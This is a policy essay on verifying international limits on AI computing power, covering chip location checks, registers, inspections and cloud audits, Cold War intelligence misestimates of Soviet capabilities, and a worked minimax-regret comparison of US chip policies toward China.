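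Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the job of checking limits on computing power into three tasks: tracking new chips from the factory, finding existing chips that nobody has declared, and making sure declared chips aren't used for anything forbidden. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first.

### Timing a chip's reply

The cheapest way to check a chip's location is to time its replies to a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark. The server sends the chip a challenge, and the chip answers using a secret key that identifies it. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 2 milliseconds or less, the chip can be at most 200 kilometres away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a Singapore landmark over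 fibre.

An owner who delays a chip's reply to a landmark server only makes the chip look farther away. The weakness is that internet traffic takes detours, so the checker has to allow more time than the distance requires, and a smuggler with a private fibre line can use the extra time to keep the chip farther away than it appears. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) suggests placing many landmarks near countries where diversion is likely and keeping a register of where each chip should be. It estimates the cost at under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers.

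Engineers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool now monitors more than 100,000 chips, a tiny part of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that American designers had sold by the end of 2025. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool (Martin 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

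Nvidia's announcement weakens its industry's main objection. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements in the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Representative Bill Foster's account that Nvidia staff had told him they could track the chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, complains of a catch-22 in which the industry wants the technology proven at global scale before anyone deploys it at that scale. However, a tracking tool that a hostile owner cannot fool is harder to build than one that cooperative customers install.

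Timed replies give no information about a chip in a warehouse or on a ship, because a chip replies only when it is installed and connected. They also don't show who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* notes that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. A smuggled chip will usually give no reply, which is useful only if a register shows that it should have replied.

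Timed replies compare well with other ways of checking a chip's location. In an interview with Tavenner (2026) for *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said that he and two colleagues had assessed five kinds of location check. They judged only timed replies and physical inspections to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. They then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies did.

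Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips but also accepts other methods, such as on-site audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill asks only for "periodic" audits, which an owner could anticipate. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill. In November, the Chip Security Act had been one of three candidates for attachment.

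### Registers and random requests

Nobody keeps a full register of AI chips. BIS has licence applications and export filings, which show what companies shipped but not what a data centre holds today. Nvidia often sells to server makers or distributors, who sell to resellers. An exporter is liable for a later diversion only if it knew about it or ignored warning signs. Avellar and Grunewald rate checks on export documents as weak, because a moderately competent smuggler can forge the documents.

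Outside researchers can partly trace where chips go. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records to follow restricted Nvidia chips to universities and to study who owns an importer of $4.6 billion worth of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced chips to the companies that own them, but has matched only 15 percent to specific buildings. They think a more thorough search would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

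With a register, BIS could pick serial numbers at random and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate. If a share f of the registered chips has gone missing, the chance that n requests hit at least one missing chip is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5 percent of chips are missing, 60 requests to swap a chip give a 95 percent chance of finding out. The number of requests needed barely depends on how many chips there are, so 60 could test a whole country. Avellar and Grunewald argue that the burden on owners would be small because about nine in every 2,000 chips fail each year and need swapping anyway. That holds for a large population of chips, but 60 requests to a single site with 2,000 chips would be nearly seven times its normal number of swaps in a year.

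Random requests would also improve estimates of smuggling, which rest on a guess about how much of it is detected. A few hundred would measure how many registered chips are missing, but not where they went.

The Georgetown researchers, however, judge mail-in inspections insecure. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that an owner could send a replica with a copied serial number. Inspectors could reduce that risk by switching the chip on and checking its secret key. A register of new exports could be ready in about a year, but adding chips already sold would require cooperation from their owners and foreign governments.

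### Inspecting data centres and factories

Inspectors already visit foreign buyers, and they learn more from a visit than from any document. But visits are expensive for an agency as small as BIS, and a prepared owner can still deceive an inspector. In the Supermicro case, American prosecutors allege that the defendants had already shipped the servers to China and filled a site with non-working copies that had labels and serial numbers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald propose that the company name its representatives in advance, so that inspectors can check their credentials on arrival, and that inspectors test whether the machines work.

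Video inspections are cheaper than visits. An auditor can direct an employee with a camera to open a particular rack or hold up a code, which makes it harder to substitute a recording or an AI-generated feed. Avellar and Grunewald would use timed replies for routine monitoring, video when something looks wrong, and visits for the riskiest cases. They also note that International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors concentrated on the facilities Iraq had declared and missed its secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s.

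Anyone checking an agreement with China could use satellites to find large undeclared data centres without Beijing's permission, but smaller ones are harder to spot. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs big cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a program for recognising data centres in satellite images that found every one above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. They conclude that outsiders can mostly find sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents that nobody is trying to hide, but cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000.

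The 10-megawatt figure comes from one public study, and intelligence agencies may do better. They may also have agents or intercepted messages, which do not depend on a building's appearance.

Chip factories are fewer and harder to hide than data centres. TSMC makes nearly all advanced processors, three companies outside China make most high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. The United States and its allies could therefore track most new chips at the source. They could not do this for the chips SMIC makes for Huawei, because foreign inspectors have no right to count them. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements. Seven included inspectors at data centres and six would track chip production, but only three included inspections of chip factories.

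### Checking cloud customers

Cloud companies already record which customers used which chips and for how long, because they charge for them. Avellar and Grunewald would have auditors convert these records into total arithmetic:

operations = peak speed per chip × share of peak speed achieved × seconds × number of chips

Companies could also identify who owns each customer and check whether the customer's stated purpose fits its business. A biology laboratory that suddenly rented thousands of chips would warrant questions. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an experiment in which a program recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signals such as power use and network traffic, though the customers were not trying to disguise their work.

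The November rule gives these checks a legal purpose because suppliers must now know whether a data centre provides too much compute to Chinese companies. *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026) reports that the limit includes compute that reaches a Chinese company through a third party, though some recommendation systems for shops and social media are exempt. Malaysia is also considering a law to supervise its data centres and their use of advanced chips. Local inspectors would greatly help BIS, which has no general right to enter buildings in Johor.

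A customer can hide behind a front company or divide its work among providers to stay under a limit. The November limit equals roughly 760 H100-equivalents at a single site or connected sites. At 40 percent of peak speed, that many chips would do about 10^25 operations in a year. Ten unconnected contracts just under the limit would, in theory, provide about 10^26. Training one model across ten such sites is difficult, and Ansari says startups have managed it only for models of up to about 10 billion parameters. DeepSeek's larger V4 model has 160 times as many.

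Checks on cloud computing could work quickly against Chinese companies that rent chips abroad, but they would reveal little about a Chinese company training on its own chips in Inner Mongolia.

### Features built into the chip

Chips could also be built to measure their own work or to run only when authorized. The H100 already counts its operations and can prove which software it has loaded. But Nvidia designed the counters to find faults, not to stop an owner from falsifying them, and the H100's secure mode does not work across the many chips that frontier training requires.

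Engineers have proposed stronger controls that would restrict chips without a current licence. In one design, thousands of tiny circuits across the chip would each allow a fixed amount of work before requiring a new licence. Each circuit needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would use about half a percent of an H100's transistors. In another design, a chip without a current licence would slow to 1 percent of its normal speed. Reuters reported that Foster planned a bill in 2025 to make regulators write rules that would stop unlicensed chips from starting up.

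Another approach lets inspectors check a training run afterwards. The developer's chips regularly save a fingerprint of the model's parameters, which is a short code that changes if any parameter changes. Inspectors choose a few stretches of the run, repeat them and check whether the fingerprints match. Matching fingerprints would show that the declared run took place as described, but the check would not reveal a second run on undeclared chips.

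None of this is close to ready for an agreement between rivals. Ansari cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to 4 years, with another 4 years before enough data centres have the new chips. If work began in 2027, the system would be in wide use between 2032 and 2035. Chipmaking is concentrated enough that a few governments could impose such features, but Ansari estimates that this concentration could weaken between 2032 and 2036.

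### How many hidden chips would break a limit

Suppose the two governments agree that nobody may use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second, and a long training run might achieve 40 percent of that. A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would then do 4 × 10^18 operations per second and reach the limit in 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 290 days. A site with 100,000 would need 29 days.

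The table shows how long hidden sites would take to reach different limits. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed set ceilings ranging from 10^24 to 10^27.

| Hidden H100s | 10^24 | 10^25 | 10^26 | 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

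A limit of 10^27 operations is fairly easy to check. A hidden site would need about 80,000 H100s or more to break it within a year, and would draw at least about 80 megawatts. With a limit of 10^26, inspectors would have most of a year to find a site of 10,000 H100s before it broke the limit. With a limit of 10^24, a hundred chips in a shipping container could break it in 290 days, and satellites would not detect them.

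Limits also have to fall over time to keep the same effect, because developers learn to train equally good models with less compute. If the compute needed halves every year, a limit of 10^26 operations has to drop to 10^25 in a little over three years. The number of chips needed to exceed the limit in a month then falls from 100,000 to 10,000, and satellites can miss a cluster that small if the owner tries to hide it.

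The middle estimate of China's chip stock is about 3 million H100-equivalents, and the high and low estimates differ by more than that. A hidden site with 100,000 chips would hold about 3 percent of the middle estimate, too few to detect by subtracting the chips China declared from the chips foreigners think it has. Inspectors would need an estimate about thirty times as precise, or another way to find the chips.

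The calculation probably overstates how easy cheating would be. Hidden chips may be scattered, broken or too poorly connected to train a large model, and developers often need several attempts to train one. Better methods for training across distant sites would make scattered chips easier to use.

A ceiling on training compute can also fail when everyone obeys it. A developer can distil a stronger model, use more compute to run a model than to train it, or improve an existing model with extra training, which Ansari notes usually takes less than 1 percent of the original compute. A Chinese laboratory that trained on an American model's answers could stay well under the ceiling and still gain abilities the ceiling was meant to prevent.

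### If the estimate of home production is wrong

Companies outside China have records of the chips made there, such as Nvidia's sales figures and TSMC's production figures. If Beijing declared its imported chips under an agreement, Washington could compare the declaration with those records. Chips made in China have no such outside record, so an agreement gets harder to check as their share grows.

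At the end of 2025, Chinese-designed chips made up about 30 percent of the compute that Chinese companies used. A system that tracks American chips would miss these, and it would also miss the smuggled chips that made up another fifth, because their owners will not volunteer to be tracked. If Washington underestimates Chinese production, it may build a tracking system that works as designed but covers a shrinking share of Chinese compute. Under Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Huawei in 2030, most new Chinese compute would probably be outside that system.

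Small errors in counting factory output would matter too. A silicon wafer fits about 140 pieces of the size used in Huawei's Ascend 950. If 35 percent of them work, one wafer yields 25 finished chips, equal to about 12 H100s. Hiding the equivalent of 100,000 H100s would take about 8,000 wafers, roughly 1 percent of what SMIC can process in a year on its advanced lines. Inspectors might find it easier to count high-bandwidth memory, which is scarcer, but Huawei also makes a version of the 950 that doesn't use it.

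An American official who overestimates Chinese production, believing that China already makes several million good chips a year, may conclude that no agreement could be checked and refuse to discuss one. If China in fact depends mainly on foreign chips and memory, the official has turned down an agreement when it would have been easiest to verify. Verification may become harder as Chinese factories expand.

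A first exchange of declarations would help show which mistake a government was making. Beijing would face an awkward choice, though, because an honest declaration would include smuggled chips. Chinese companies would probably want Washington to promise not to use the list to prosecute their suppliers or cut off their repairs.

### Tampering, secrecy and unequal burdens

Critics worry that hackers could exploit features designed for inspectors. R Street Institute's *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) argues that the Chip Security Act would build an "attack surface", meaning more places for an intruder to break in. The risk depends on the feature. A timed reply uses an identity key that the chip already has, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund notes that chips already report their temperature and power use. A remote off-switch is much riskier, because an intruder who controlled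 it could disable thousands of data centres.

Owners may also tamper with the chips. Ansari thinks existing protections can deal with companies that alter software to avoid a rule. A government with a specialist laboratory could open a chip and alter its circuits, but doing that to thousands of chips would be slow and expensive. Ansari considers a chip that nobody can break into unrealistic, and therefore suggests aiming for chips that show signs of tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use. This approach works only if inspectors can examine the chips.

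Secrecy is a harder objection, because an inspector who sees enough to verify a training run might also learn how a company trains its models. Each government would suspect the other's inspectors of spying. One answer is to repeat parts of the run on a cluster that both sides trust, so that neither side takes a copy of the model. Another is to limit what inspectors check. They could confirm that a building's chips are switched off, for example, without learning what the chips had been used for.

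Beijing also has reason to suspect that the burden would fall mainly on China. In July 2025 its cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that the H20 had location tracking and could be shut down remotely (Schneier, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*, 2025). Weeks later, Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly placed trackers in some chip shipments. Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025) criticised the practice. The trackers will not have reassured Beijing, although a tracker in a shipment is different from a switch inside every chip.

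One proposal would make a chip's licence depend on several governments, so that none could switch the chip off alone. Ansari says nobody has worked out the details. Sensors outside the chip, which measure power and network traffic, may be easier to accept because they can work with both Nvidia and Huawei chips. If the same rules applied to both countries, most inspections would take place in the United States, which has several times China's compute. American companies, rather than Chinese ones, might then complain about the burden.

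### Tools for both purposes

Export controls and an agreement would use the same tools for different purposes. To enforce export controls, Washington needs to know whether a chip has reached a forbidden place, and it can threaten to stop selling to a buyer who refuses to answer. An agreement would allow both countries to have chips, so the tools would have to show how each country uses them, including chips that Washington never sold.

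| Method | Time to deploy | For export controls | For a US–China limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed replies | About a year | Useful for new American chips | Can show that declared chips have not moved |
| Register and random requests | About a year for new exports | Useful, and measures diversion | Useful if China registers its own chips |
| Inspections | In use now | Useful for the riskiest buyers | Essential, and must include factories |
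| Cloud customer checks | Months to a year | Useful against rented compute | Of little use for chips that developers own |
| Built-in meters and licences | Six to eight years | Useful later | The best way to measure training |

Registers and inspections seem best suited to both purposes, and governments could start on them soon. Avellar and Grunewald hope that enforcing export controls will let governments test the methods before they are needed for an agreement. That practice would be valuable, but it could make China less willing to accept the same methods later. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which made an early case for timed replies, presents them mainly as a way to catch smugglers, and Chinese officials asked to accept them in an agreement would know this. Washington could offer to put the same equipment in American data centres, where Chinese inspectors could check it.

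## How earlier estimates of rivals went wrong

American governments have misjudged a rival's strength before, once by a factor of about fifty. Historians can now check several of those forecasts because the CIA has declassified many of its files and former Soviet officials have given their own accounts.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans came to believe in a "missile gap", a growing Soviet lead in ICBMs. That December American intelligence forecast that Moscow could have 500 ICBMs ready between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970).

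By February 1960 the agencies had lowered their forecast and were counting launchers instead of missiles. The table gives their joint figures and the Air Force's dissent, both from the United States Intelligence Board's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*. The last column gives the number that analysts later established, from a CIA history reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

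| Soviet ICBM launchers | Joint forecast | Air Force forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140 to 200 | 185 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250 to 350 | 385 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350 to 450 | 640 | 91 |

U.S. intelligence agencies' joint forecast of how many intercontinental missile launchers the Soviet Union would have in mid-1961 was 35 to 50 times too high. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25, which was still too high.

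The Americans monitored Soviet test flights and knew a good deal about the missile, but they knew almost nothing about how many the factories were making. They estimated the number by asking what Soviet planners would want. The Intelligence Board calculated that 400 to 500 launchers in 1961 could do severe damage to American bomber bases. It doubted that Moscow would build that many but still expected a large force. But Soviet leaders had decided in 1958 to build only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better one.

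There was evidence against a large Soviet ICBM force. Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's missile branch, thought that building one would take up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen any sign of them. The Air Force replied that the spies and cameras must be missing something. In February 1959, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev falsely announced that his country was mass-producing ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June accepted this as fact.

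After Sputnik the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at the same time. In 1961 the missile gap favoured the United States. In his speech *Mutual Deterrence*, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara (1967) listed 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos and 656 missile launchers on submarines.

### The size of the Soviet economy

In 1959 CIA director Allen Dulles warned Congress that if Soviet industry went on growing by 8 or 9 percent a year, the gap between the two economies would be "dangerously narrowed" by 1970. John F. Kennedy raised the same fear in the first presidential debate of 1960. The forecasters had assumed that a few years of very fast growth would continue for a decade. *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* (2018) explains that, by the CIA's own later figures, Soviet output rose only from 48 percent of American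 output in 1961 to 51 percent in 1969.

Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan claimed that the CIA had estimated the Soviet economy at three times its real size, and that the United States had gone into debt in the 1980s to arm against a collapsing country. The CIA's 1984 estimate put Soviet output at 55 percent of American output, so Moynihan's claim would put the true figure at about 18 percent. *Assessing Soviet Economic Performance During the Cold War* concludes that the CIA's figures were probably too high, but by much less than Moynihan claimed.

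The CIA's habit of publishing a single number was part of the trouble. Soviet output looked much larger in dollar prices than in rouble prices, and the agency took the geometric mean of the two. If Soviet output were 47 percent of US output in roubles and 75 percent in dollars, for example, the published figure would be √(47 × 75), or about 59 percent. MacEachin, who used to run the CIA's analysis, admits in *CIA Assessments of the Soviet Union* that the agency also failed to allow fully for the poor quality of Soviet goods. But from 1964 on, the CIA reported that Soviet growth was slowing. MacEachin had a reputation to defend, but a panel of outside economists also concluded in 1991 that nobody who read the CIA's annual reports could think the Soviet economy was booming. It is therefore hard to blame the arms spending of the 1980s on the agency's estimates.

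### The first Soviet bomb

In July 1948 the CIA estimated that the most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb was mid-1953 and the earliest was mid-1950. Its analysts repeated the estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested a bomb. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, found that the CIA repeated it again in September, three days before President Truman announced the test.

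Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, traces the error to two assumptions. Analysts expected the Soviet project to follow the American timetable, although Soviet scientists had spies' reports, captured German experts and the certainty that a bomb would work. They also assumed that Moscow was short of uranium because the United States and Britain had bought up the rich ore abroad and restricted exports of equipment.

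Analysts had evidence that the Soviet Union had more uranium ore than they estimated. In 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that it was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. Calcium of that purity had no use except in extracting uranium metal, and the United States made only 3 to 5 tons of it a year. The shipments were enough to produce about 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts decided that the Soviet Union could not have that much ore and did not revise their estimate. The earliest date they gave for a Soviet bomb, January 1950, was four months after the first Soviet test.

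The export restrictions did make production harder for Soviet factories, which had to use ore with as little as 1 or 2 percent uranium. The mistake was to assume that this difficulty would reliably delay the Soviets.

### Biological weapons after the treaty

The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 and destroyed its stocks. In 1972 it joined the Soviet Union and other countries in signing a treaty that banned them. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014) reports that the Soviet leadership had approved a massive expansion of its own programme a few months earlier. The programme came to include 40 to 50 facilities and could have produced thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

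Britain's draft of the Biological Weapons Convention included on-site inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators removed them. The Soviet Union carried out much of its biological weapons work in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to be civilian. In 1979, an anthrax outbreak downwind of a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk made Western governments suspicious, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, the National Security Archive recounts. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after the director of one of its institutes defected in October 1989, 17 years after the treaty was signed.

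Soviet officers also lied to their own leaders about the programme, so even an honest answer from Moscow might have been wrong. The Americans practised some deception too, using a double agent who told Moscow until mid-1971 that the United States still had a secret programme. Leitenberg doubts that this influenced the Soviet decision, but it was a remarkable risk to take with a rival that was deciding whether to disarm.

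### Recent forecasts about China

In 2022 Washington tried to stop Chinese factories from making chips more advanced than the 14-nanometre generation. In August 2023 Huawei began to sell a phone with a 7-nanometre-class processor made by SMIC. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told Congress the next month that she had no evidence China could make such chips "at scale". That may have been true at the time, but SMIC has since gone into mass production. The phone's chip should have surprised people less, because TSMC had made such chips years earlier with the same kind of machines.

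Forecasts of Huawei's 2025 AI chip output differed by a factor of five. Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress in June that Huawei would make 200,000 that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). The Wire China reported that Nvidia told the government Huawei would sell 1 million. Epoch AI's best estimate is now about 800,000. If that is right, Kessler's figure was a quarter of the actual number and Nvidia's was 25 percent too high.

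Kessler did not explain his figure in that hearing, but Huawei's supply from TSMC would account for much of the difference. Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC in breach of the controls, and SemiAnalysis says this stock sustained Huawei's production through 2024 and 2025. Each 910C needs two dies, so the stock was enough for up to 1.4 million 910Cs. Anyone who counted only what SMIC could make would have assumed that the restrictions had worked, repeating the mistake about Soviet uranium.

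Popular accounts once exaggerated how far Chinese models lagged, putting them years behind, and opinion then swung the other way. DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, on 20 January 2025. The investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment". A week after the release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day, partly because investors thought developers would need fewer chips.

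Both reactions went too far. Chinese models were still about eight months behind American ones at the end of 2025, and Nvidia's shipments have kept growing. Anthropic's Dario Amodei made the best forecast, a cautious one. He wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older.

### What analysts do with silence

Secrecy explains why analysts lacked facts in all of the Soviet cases, but not why they overestimated in some and underestimated in others. The direction of the error depended on what they already believed about the Soviet Union. In 1960 they thought it was aggressive and so must be building missiles, and they reasoned that a lack of evidence for missile sites did not mean there were none. In 1947 they dismissed evidence of large-scale uranium production because they thought the country was too short of ore and equipment to be building a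 bomb.

Americans also both overestimated and underestimated the Soviet Union by assuming it resembled the United States. American planners valued long-range missiles and assumed that Soviet planners would rush to build them. American scientists had needed years to get from a first reactor to a bomb and assumed that Soviet scientists would need at least as long. An analyst today might similarly assume that Beijing wants artificial general intelligence because American companies do, or that a Chinese laboratory needs as many chips as an American one.

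### Who gains from a high or low estimate

In the 1960 estimate, the Air Force, which would get most of the money for American missiles, expected about 200 Soviet launchers by mid-1961. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, expected about 50. The main parties in the debate about China also have something to gain, and several could gain from either an overestimate or an underestimate.

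| Party | Gain if China looks strong | Gain if China looks weak |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sellers | Controls look useless | Sales look harmless |
| American AI developers | Public money, and limits on Chinese rivals | Investors' confidence in their lead |
| Commerce Department | More staff for enforcement | Its controls look successful |
| Armed forces and intelligence agencies | Larger budgets | Little |
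| Chinese AI companies | Customers and investors | Subsidies and access to foreign chips |
| Beijing | Controls look futile, and it can bargain harder | Less alarm in Washington |

Huawei's statements in September 2026 show how a company can want to appear both strong and short of supply. Its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said that its Ascend chips now outsold Nvidia's in China (ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports this from The Register). The claim is believable, mainly because Beijing has kept most of Nvidia's chips out. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in the same month Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip by nine months and admitted that it could not meet demand. DW reported in July that Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot were all planning to go public, which gave developers in both countries a further reason to exaggerate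 their progress to investors.

A source with an interest in an estimate may still be right. The Army and Navy had a reason to lower their forecast, yet it was the closest. Nvidia had a reason to exaggerate Huawei's output, yet its estimate was much closer than the Commerce Department's. Amodei also has an interest, since he runs a competitor of DeepSeek. An interest is a good reason to ask for the data behind a figure, but not to assume that the opposite is true.

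### Policies that worked despite the error

Satellite reconnaissance was the best policy to come out of the missile scare, because it would have been worth having whether the Soviet Union had 4 missiles or 400. President Eisenhower approved the CIA's satellite programme in February 1958, a few months after Sputnik. Its first successful flight, in August 1960, returned more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 spy plane flights combined. Within about a year, these pictures and help from a Soviet colonel spying for the West had disproved the forecast. According to a document from the NRO, the agency that operates the satellites, President Johnson said of them in 1967, "They let me know how many missiles the enemy has."

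Eisenhower also made a mistake when he stopped the U-2 flights for sixteen months at the height of the controversy, partly to help arms control talks and partly because Moscow complained. The pause avoided some diplomatic trouble but left the forecasters without new evidence.

The results for weapons were more mixed. Missiles in silos and submarines are hard to destroy in a surprise attack, so they were useful against a Soviet force of any size. The number of missiles the United States built is harder to justify. McNamara said that security required planning for "a worst plausible case", and when the United States was deciding how many to build, that case was far worse than the truth.

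The United States lost less by giving up biological weapons than the Soviet deception suggests. It still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and the Soviet systems for delivering biological weapons could not reach the contiguous United States. The policy's weakness was that the treaty had no inspections. Moscow might have refused to sign a treaty that required them, but in that case Western governments could have relied less on the one it did sign.

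### How far the comparison with AI goes

These cases are famous because the estimates were wrong, so they can help show why such estimates fail, but not how often they fail or whether analysts usually err high or low.

Chinese models are much easier to judge than Soviet missiles were, because outsiders can test them. Estimates of China's compute are less certain, but analysts can use Nvidia's accounts and TSMC's production figures, and the CIA had no equivalent for Soviet missiles.

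Unreleased models and hidden chips are more like the Soviet biological weapons programme. Satellites may miss them, so analysts would probably learn about them from people, which took 17 years in the Soviet case.

Officials also have much less time to correct an error about AI. The missile forecast stood for almost four years and did limited harm, partly because the Soviet force was growing slowly. If officials today took four years to correct an estimate of China's lag, the models it described would be long out of use.

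## Comparing policies by regret: a worked example

Officials who cannot correct an estimate in time can still work out how badly each policy would do if the estimate were wrong. Decision theorists have several rules for this, each of which needs a list of policies, a list of possible situations, called states, and a score for every policy in every state. Nobody has reliable scores for policy toward China, so all the scores below are invented. They cannot establish which policy is best, but they help show which facts the choice depends on and where each rule goes wrong.

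### Expected value and regret

The most familiar rule is to choose the policy with the highest expected value. The official gives each state s a probability p(s), multiplies it by V(a, s), the score of policy a in that state, and adds up the results:

E(a) = sum over s of p(s) × V(a, s)

Weighing each outcome by its probability works well for an insurer with records of thousands of fires. An official asking whether China will soon make enough good chips has no such records, and two officials may reasonably give very different probabilities.

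The statistician Leonard Savage put forward a rule that needs no probabilities in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). It works with regret, which the household buying heating oil counted in euros and the official counts in points:

R(a, s) = [largest V(b, s) among all available policies b] − V(a, s)

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, called this difference "loss". He thought the word "regret" was charged with emotion and might suggest that people always find out what their choice cost them. Economists use it anyway. The minimax regret rule is to find each policy's largest regret in any state, and choose the policy for which that number is smallest:

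choose a to minimise [largest R(a, s) among all states s]

Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, calls this choice "uniformly nearest to optimal" because it makes the largest possible shortfall from the best policy as small as it can be.

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), RAND adapted regret to long-range planning. Its analysts use a computer to generate a very large number of possible futures and calculate each strategy's regret in them, using several measures of success because the people affected want different things. They call a strategy robust if its regret is small across a wide range of futures and measures. They then search for futures in which it fails. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, calls this search stress-testing and warns that seeking better predictions can be counterproductive.

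### Three policies and three states

Suppose an American official is choosing among three policies. Denial keeps advanced chips from Chinese developers. Open sales let them buy all but the newest chips. Conditional controls allow limited sales of older chips, and officials tighten or relax the limits as they learn more. Talks could accompany any of the three, so the table has no separate row for them.

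In the first state, China is far behind, and current estimates of its capacity are too high. In the second state, the estimates are right, so the best Chinese models trail by four to eight months and Chinese factories make a small fraction of the compute that Nvidia does. In the third state, China is close to the United States and makes enough good chips to stay close. Higher scores are better for the United States.

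| Invented scores | China far behind | As measured | Close on its own chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Open sales | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Conditional controls | 7 | 6 | 5 |

The scores follow the arguments of each policy's supporters, who say that denial works while Chinese developers need American chips and that selling matters most when Huawei is a serious competitor. Each regret is the best score in the column minus the policy's own score.

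| Regret | China far behind | As measured | Close on its own chips | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Open sales | 6 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| Conditional controls | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

An official who follows minimax regret chooses conditional controls because they are the second-best policy in all three columns.

The result is fairly fragile. If denial scored 5 in the third column instead of 2, its largest regret would be 1 and it would win. Two one-point errors are enough for a tie. If denial scored 3 in the third column and conditional controls scored 6 in the first, both would have a largest regret of 3. The comparison also depends on a point meaning the same thing in every column. An official who valued a point in the first column twice as much as a point elsewhere would double the regrets there, and denial and conditional controls would tie at 4.

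The middle column does not affect the result, even though it describes the state with the most evidence. Without it, the largest regrets are still 4, 6 and 2. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) shows that the same problem arises whenever a planner has one quantity to set, such as how powerful a chip to allow, and the cost in each scenario rises steadily on either side of its lowest point. At most two scenarios then determine the answer, however many the planner lists. The planner avoids choosing arbitrary probabilities but makes a similarly arbitrary choice of scenarios. If an official left out the third column, for example, denial would have no regret.

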